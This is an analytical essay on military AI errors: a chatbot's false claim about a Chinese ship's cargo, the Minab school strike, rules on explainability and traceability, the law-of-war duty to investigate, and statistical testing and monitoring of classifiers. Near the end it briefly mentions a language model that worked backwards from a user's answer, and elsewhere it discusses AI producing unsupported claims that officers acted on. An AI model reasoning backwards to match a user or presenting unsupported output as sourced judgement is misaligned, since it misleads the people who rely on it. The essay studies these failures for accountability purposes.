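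The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, the usual word for a claim that a language model invents. That may be right, but the published facts also fit other explanations, most of which are easy to test with the right records.

| Possible origin of the false claim | How to test it | Requires the weights? |
|---|---|---|
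| A document that the chatbot received was wrong | Read the documents | No |
| The analyst's question suggested the answer | Ask the same version again in neutral words | No, but it requires access to that version |
| The model mistook an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one | Remove or reword that line of the manifest and repeat the request | No, but it requires access to that version |
| The model invented the claim | Search every input for a source, then trace the answer | Only for the tracing |
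| The second use of AI removed doubts that the first answer had expressed | Compare the first answer with the finished report | No |

Each of these origins calls for a different repair. If the manifest described a pump in ambiguous terms, analysts need a specialist to check such descriptions. If the second step turned "may be consistent with nuclear use" into an unqualified statement, the formatting tool needs a rule against changing how certain a claim is. Several origins could also have combined, for instance if a leading question made an ambiguous part look sinister.

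CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the public account leaves unclear whether the claim about its cargo was false or only unsupported. One source called the report "entirely false", and officials may well have known the real cargo. But as described, the closer look at the intelligence gives stronger evidence that the claim was unsupported than that the cargo was harmless. The lack of support was enough reason to stop the boarding.

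The officials did not need to know how the chatbot had reached its conclusion either, because they compared the report with its sources. Examining the network's internal computations might have helped later to find out why the model had made the claim. If no source contained it, engineers could test whether a familiar name had triggered a guess, as in the Karpathy case. The attempt would probably fail, because tracing often fails even on short prompts and the analyst's chatbot had drawn on both public and classified material. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive names the model, so it is not publicly known whether anyone could still obtain its weights.

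Much of the harm came from presenting the chatbot's answer as a standard report. Officers normally expect such a report to reflect an analyst's judgement of the sources, but the second use of AI reproduced the format without that judgement. Invented figures show why this matters when the cargo is so rare. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags one ship in 1,000. Among 10,000 ships it will flag about 11, only one of which carries the components, so a flag has a 9 per cent chance of being right. A commander who knew that the claim came from a chatbot could demand a second source before launching aircraft, but would have no reason to consider these odds if the report showed only the familiar layout. A permanent label identifying the report as AI-generated, with the source of each claim, would have alerted every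 reader to the risk.

The analyst also made an error of commission by acting on a wrong output. Requiring one person to check the chatbot's answer would not necessarily have helped, since the analyst was that person and missed the mistake. According to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, and the armed forces had no common standard for catching them. Different organisations used different systems and safety procedures. Officials looked again because a plan to board a Chinese ship was so serious, but they might never recheck a false claim about a minor warehouse.

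### Requests for inquiries

In March, more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much AI was used in the strikes on Iran and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack on the school in Minab as a war crime, Albergotti reports. In July, more than two dozen senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose its findings on the attack. They wrote that they saw "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" and requested a plan to prevent another such strike. They also said the Iranian death toll would make the attack the US military's worst case of civilian harm since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

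The Pentagon told Reuters that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Congress in May that it was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. By early July investigators had finished much of their work and Central Command was reviewing it, according to the Associated Press, while Hegseth promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN, reports that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence. In September the public was still learning of the findings through officials who spoke to reporters, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. After the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon publicly accepted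 responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

Later that September, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called in a letter for investigations of both incidents by inspectors general, who audit and investigate government departments from within. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that the senators wanted the inspectors to have unrestricted access and to publish more of their findings. The senators blamed a Pentagon strategy that, in their view, treats rules for AI as obstacles to its rapid adoption.

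The letter describes both incidents as cases of spurious AI output, caused by outdated data or hallucination. That wording goes beyond the evidence for Minab, where the only known false statement was in a database. It could also lead an inquiry to examine the wrong records. For the school, inspectors would need the history of the target entry, the images reviewers opened, Maven's logs and the approval records. For the ship, they would need the analyst's questions, the documents the chatbot retrieved, both of its outputs and the exact model version.

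The senators also asked whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had occurred without becoming public. To find out, inspectors would have to look beyond the cases that officials already recognise as errors. They could take a random sample of past targets and AI-assisted reports and check each against its sources.

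## What military rules and the law of war require to be explained

Inspectors can examine only the records somebody kept, and armed forces often keep records because a rule requires it. Several military rules call for AI to be "explainable" or "traceable". Most don't specify whether these terms apply to the neural network itself, the weapon's effects or its staff's understanding of it.

### The operative words

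The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020 apply more widely, to chatbots as well as munitions, and one of them requires AI to be "traceable". NATO adopted similar principles in 2021. That year the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, recommended that states ban some autonomous weapons.

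| Text | Operative words | What they apply to | Would documents, tests and logs be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources in a weapon | Probably |
| "Traceable" principle | "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources" | All of the department's AI | Yes, if staff understand them |
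| NATO principles | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | AI applications | Probably, because reviews count |
| ICRC position | "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" | The effects of an autonomous weapon | Tests might be, but logs come too late |

The directive requires staff to be able to explain the technology, which is a weaker requirement than explaining each output. An engineer could describe how the developers chose the training pictures, how the classifier performed in tests and when it tends to fail, without knowing why it gave one lorry a confidence of 0.94. On a stricter reading, staff who cannot explain a technology's individual errors cannot explain the technology. The looser reading fits the directive better, because its drafters plainly expected weapons to contain AI and hardly any deep network could meet the stricter requirement.

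The "traceable" principle is easier to meet with paperwork, since it also covers design procedures and documentation. It applies to faults outside the neural network as well. For example, a properly auditable target database would show when someone last observed the building in Minab.

The ICRC's recommendation is the strictest, because it would make a weapon illegal if its effects could not be predicted and explained. It applies to the weapon's effects rather than its computations. A commander who knew from extensive trials what a munition would hit, and in which conditions it would go astray, might be able to predict and explain its effects without understanding how its neural network works. Neither the recommendation nor NATO's principles, which are political commitments, bind states.

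Directive 3000.09 governs weapon systems, but the two incidents of 2026 involved Maven and the chatbot that misread the ship's manifest, both software whose output people act on. This leaves a gap, because the directive's word "explainable" does not clearly apply to a program that only recommends targets. A weapon that contains a neural network falls under the directive like any other, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI.

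CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead, though it also doubts that they are precise enough for new platforms that use AI in new ways. Under CSIS's proposal, Maven's developers would have to meet the directive's requirements for weapons. A drawback is that the same platform also searches documents and tracks munitions supplies, so reviewers would have to decide which parts of it count as a weapon.

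The EU's AI Act contains a much more specific duty to keep logs, but not for armed forces. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells one image classifier to both a police force and an army may have to provide logging for the police but not for the army. The six-month minimum would also have been too short for Minab, where the inquiry was still unpublished more than six months after the strike.

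### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritized speed. It called for new commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release and set up a board that can waive requirements not imposed by statute. Replacing models this quickly makes errors harder to investigate unless someone preserves the old versions, and the board could waive a logging rule that exists only as department policy.

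In June the president replaced the government-wide rules as well. The framework accompanying the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25, October 2024) had required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year, test them in realistic conditions and train operators not to rely on them too heavily. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and "associated guidance".

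The new memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" but does not mention explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it where necessary, which an operator can do without knowing why the system went wrong. Its passage on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the privacy of Americans, but not people whom a weapon strikes by mistake. The public text also defines "AI incident response", which includes analyzing malfunctions, but the term appears in no other section.

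One clause, meant to protect the armed forces' supply of AI, could also help investigators. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government should then at least know when a model changed, but the clause does not require anyone to keep the earlier version in working order.

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. It ordered a separate body to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. There is no public report that the updated directive has been issued. Until it is, the 2023 version remains the best guide to what the department requires.

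Congress has moved in the opposite direction. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would require autonomous weapons and other military AI to keep records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough to review an attack afterwards. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that the Senate Armed Services Committee added his measure to its version of the annual defence bill. If enacted, it would turn the requirements of Directive 3000.09 into law.

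According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's text mainly follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and takes substantial portions from Kelly's. The text keeps the duty to record the data and logic behind target selection.

For the Patriot of 2003, "decision logic" would mean the programmed criteria for classifying a track. For the lorry's classifier, it could mean the version of the weights, the scores for each category and the threshold for an alarm. An ordinary log can hold all of these, and an engineer can use them to run the frame again. The term could also mean the features of the picture that produced the label, but nobody can reliably record those at the moment of an attack. Kelly's bill requires compliance only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a court or an inspector would probably accept the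 log.

The proposed incident repository may be more useful than the records of logic. Under Kelly's bill, units would report malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses, including cases where AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement but nobody attacked it. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship would arguably count, because the repository covers AI in general, not only weapons. Rejected labels would supply some of the confirmed failures that engineers need to find a common cause. The bill is modelled on aviation safety reporting and would let operators report doubts about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal.

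The House proposal deals more directly with software such as Maven. It would require guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcome the steps in Congress but find that important gaps remain in civilian protection.

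None of these provisions was in force in early December. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the full defence bill sent to the House, is dated 8 December 2026 and had not yet become law. A narrower provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, concerns reports to Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive. Such a report could show that a weapon had skipped a review, but not why it later struck the wrong vehicle.

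### The duty to investigate

The duty to investigate under the law of war is much older than any of these rules. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, such as the wilful killing of protected civilians, and to bring them before a court. According to the ICRC's study of customary law, states must investigate all war crimes that their own forces allegedly committed. Pentagon policy also requires units to report incidents that may have violated the law of war.

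A mistaken strike is not in itself a war crime. The investigator has to establish what the attackers knew and intended, and whether they took the precautions the law requires. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

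A 1948 case shows that a commander's guilt can depend on what he knew at the time. The German general Lothar Rendulic ordered the destruction of much of the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his army through it. They did not, and the American tribunal that tried him at Nuremberg concluded that the destruction had not been necessary. It still acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged it necessary on the information he had.

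By the same standard, the commander in the lorry case would be judged on the information that the test reports, the screen and the patrols had provided before the strike. If the commander had read a report of a 40 per cent error rate in glare and still allowed strikes based on the classifier's output alone, that would be strong evidence of a failure to take precautions. An investigator could establish this from documents and testimony, without examining the network's internal workings. If the commander had never received the report, the investigator would look into who withheld it.

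The cause of the label can still matter, because the precautions that were not taken might have made no difference. In the invented replay, removing the glare alone did not change the label, so a defence lawyer could argue that a lens hood would not have saved the driver. The prosecution could reply that the warning should have led the commander to require a second sensor, which would have revealed the mistake whatever its cause. Both arguments rely on edited frames and a saved version of the classifier, and neither requires an account of the classifier's internal activity.

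In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published guidelines that treat an investigation as effective only if it can identify systemic factors behind an incident as well as individual guilt. For a neural network, these factors might include a gap in the training data or a lack of test flights at dusk. A state is responsible for violations by its forces even if no court convicts anyone. But if its forces took all feasible precautions and made an honest mistake, there may have been no violation, and the victims' families may receive only an explanation and voluntary payments.

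### Whether opaque weapons can be lawful

Before an attack, the law of war requires a commander to foresee a weapon's effects well enough to direct it at a military target and weigh the expected harm to civilians. Additional Protocol I also requires states to review a new weapon and determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Critics of opaque weapons argue that if nobody can follow how a network picks a target from an image, a commander cannot foresee what it will strike and a reviewer cannot rule out unlawful behaviour.

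Liz O'Sullivan, who resigned from a technology company over its military work, wrote that when people ask why a weapon killed someone, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do". Her argument assumes that accountability requires a reason for the particular death, and that if the machine made the choice, the reason must come from the machine.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, disputes the link between opacity and unpredictability. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can predict exactly what it will do, because nobody knows what it will find, but the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels or a simple computer that follows fixed rules. In his view, a commander needs to predict how the system will behave if it meets a given situation, which trials can establish without explanations.

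Trials establish it only for situations like those tested. In the study of vehicle recognition in radar images, two networks that differed only in their random starting weights performed very differently on images from an unfamiliar angle. A tester who had seen only images from the usual angle could not have predicted this difference from the design or the training data. Explanations would not necessarily have revealed the difference either, so the example is stronger evidence against Wood's confidence in prediction than for the value of explanations.

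Wood's main claim is that explanations help the people who design and repair a system much more than those who use it in combat. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody can read an explanation until the operation is over. If an operator does supervise it, an explanation brief enough to read in time may omit the factor that caused the mistake, while a complete one takes too long to read. In an example he borrows from Rudin, a network's heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a photograph of a dog. An operator who saw only the map for the wrong answer would have no reason to doubt that answer.

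Wood also fears that explanations could make armed forces careless. Commanders might assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate any similar system, and might treat an explanation screen as a formality before approving a weapon. He would rather have operators train for a long time with one particular system, as handlers do with military dogs. A good handler can often tell when a dog is about to make a mistake without knowing what goes on in its brain.

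The drone-intrusion experiment, where explanations made people too ready to agree with the system, supports Wood on this point, while DARPA's trials give some evidence against him. Long familiarity also has a weakness. Unlike a dog, a network can receive a software update that changes its behaviour overnight, and an operator may keep relying on habits learned from the old version.

A stronger objection is that Wood assumes, as he says openly, that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid striking civilians, even if they miss some real targets as a result. An investigator cannot assume this, because the investigation may be about whether it was true. If someone lowered the threshold for a "launcher" label from 0.9 to 0.6 to produce more targets, that change explains many errors and may prove recklessness. Wood's argument counts against requiring explanations on the operator's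 screen, but not against such an inquiry, since he accepts that explanations are valuable after an error.

### Limits on when an explanation is owed

Wood's argument leads to a narrower rule, under which the need for an explanation depends on the system and on what could go wrong. The rule would not cover the many autonomous weapons that contain no AI, such as ships' close-in defences. Wood also expects few unlawful mistakes in some of the tasks that opaque systems perform. His example is DARPA's air combat programme, in which neural networks have outperformed human pilots at parts of a dogfight. People may not understand how a network chooses a manoeuvre, but the enemy fighter is a lawful target regardless of that choice.

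The example works for manoeuvring, but not for deciding that the aircraft is an enemy. Misidentification led to the loss of both the Tornado and the Iranian airliner. A rule that exempted all air combat would leave out some of the gravest errors on record. Applying the limit to functions rather than to whole systems would be safer, because developers would not have to explain how a network flies but would still have to explain how it identifies targets.

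Another possible limit would let armed forces use an opaque network without explaining each output, provided they can investigate a serious error afterwards. This suits current explanation methods, which take longer than an operator has, but investigators would need the saved input and access to the network. An investigation also comes too late for the people the error killed, which is why the ICRC applies its requirement to the design and use of the weapon.

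### The comparison with human decisions

In *I, Black Box* (2019), Molly Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an Army reserve lawyer, challenges the assumption that replacing a person with a machine means losing an explanation. Kovite draws on experiments in which people misreport their own reasons. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. When asked why, they mentioned the box or their mother's habits but never the word pairs.

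In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women and then had to justify the choice. Sometimes the researchers secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. Only a quarter of the participants noticed, and the others readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as liking the woman's earrings.

Kovite finds similar failures in war. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day for a week, and Kovite suggests that this led them to see a threat. Before the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. Someone on the ground answered that they must be hostile because the Taliban held the compound, assuming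 that the aircrew had identified the right compound.

Kovite hoped that explainable AI would give better explanations than people do, and that commanders would be able to correct a machine's reasoning more easily than a soldier's. This was a reasonable hope in 2019, since DARPA's programme was only halfway through. She also thought a machine was unlikely to make the kind of circular mistake made at Kunduz, but Claude 3.5 Haiku later made a similar one when it worked backwards from a user's answer.

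Her evidence still rules out the argument that people, unlike neural networks, always give a true account of what caused their decisions. Courts do not have to accept a soldier's account of his reasons, because they can compare it with orders, recordings and what other witnesses say. The mistake at Kunduz also came to light this way, because a record of the exchange with the aircrew survived. Investigators can be just as suspicious of a language model's account of itself.

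Armed forces have a stronger reason to find the cause of a network's error than the cause of a single soldier's, even if both are equally opaque. A network cannot be punished or remember a lesson as a soldier can, so someone has to take responsibility for it. A soldier who is too quick to identify people as fighters affects one patrol, but a similar fault in a classifier affects every unit that uses the same version.

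### Repeated assessment in use

If nobody can adequately explain a network, regularly measuring its errors might serve instead. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain, because long experience had shown what it did and whom it harmed. Kelly's bill takes this approach to autonomous weapons that work without human supervision. The Pentagon's test director would have to certify that such a weapon is reliable before it is fielded, and the weapon would need new tests after any significant software update or change in the operational environment.

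The number of tests grows quickly as the acceptable error rate falls. If a classifier makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below p once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 trials without an error. For a rate of one in 1,000, it takes 2,995, and the tester may have to start again when the weights change. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the test office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee proposes to give it more work.

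Checks during operations could make up for some of this, even if nobody understands how the network works. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 2 per cent. Each week, a unit confirms the true identity of 100 randomly chosen vehicles that the classifier has labelled, and suspends the classifier if six or more labels are wrong. While the error rate stays at 2 per cent, a false alarm occurs in about 1.5 per cent of weeks. If a change of season raises the rate to 10 per cent, the unit has a 94 per cent chance of suspending the classifier after the first week.

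The commander has a sound basis for deciding whether to keep using the classifier only if the unit can identify 100 vehicles a week with certainty, which is hard in hostile territory. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a year's sample will contain only about five, and the classifier could get most of them wrong without triggering the rule. Unlike a headache treated with aspirin, an enemy can also deliberately change the conditions to defeat the classifier.

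After the strike on the lorry, the weekly figures would help an investigator judge whether the commander had reason to trust the classifier. They would not show whether the wrong label was one of the errors expected at a 2 per cent error rate or an early sign of a new fault. If tarpaulins had begun to appear on lorries only that week, a perfect record up to the previous Sunday would not have ruled out this error. The investigator would still have to edit the tarpaulin out of the frame and see whether the label changed.
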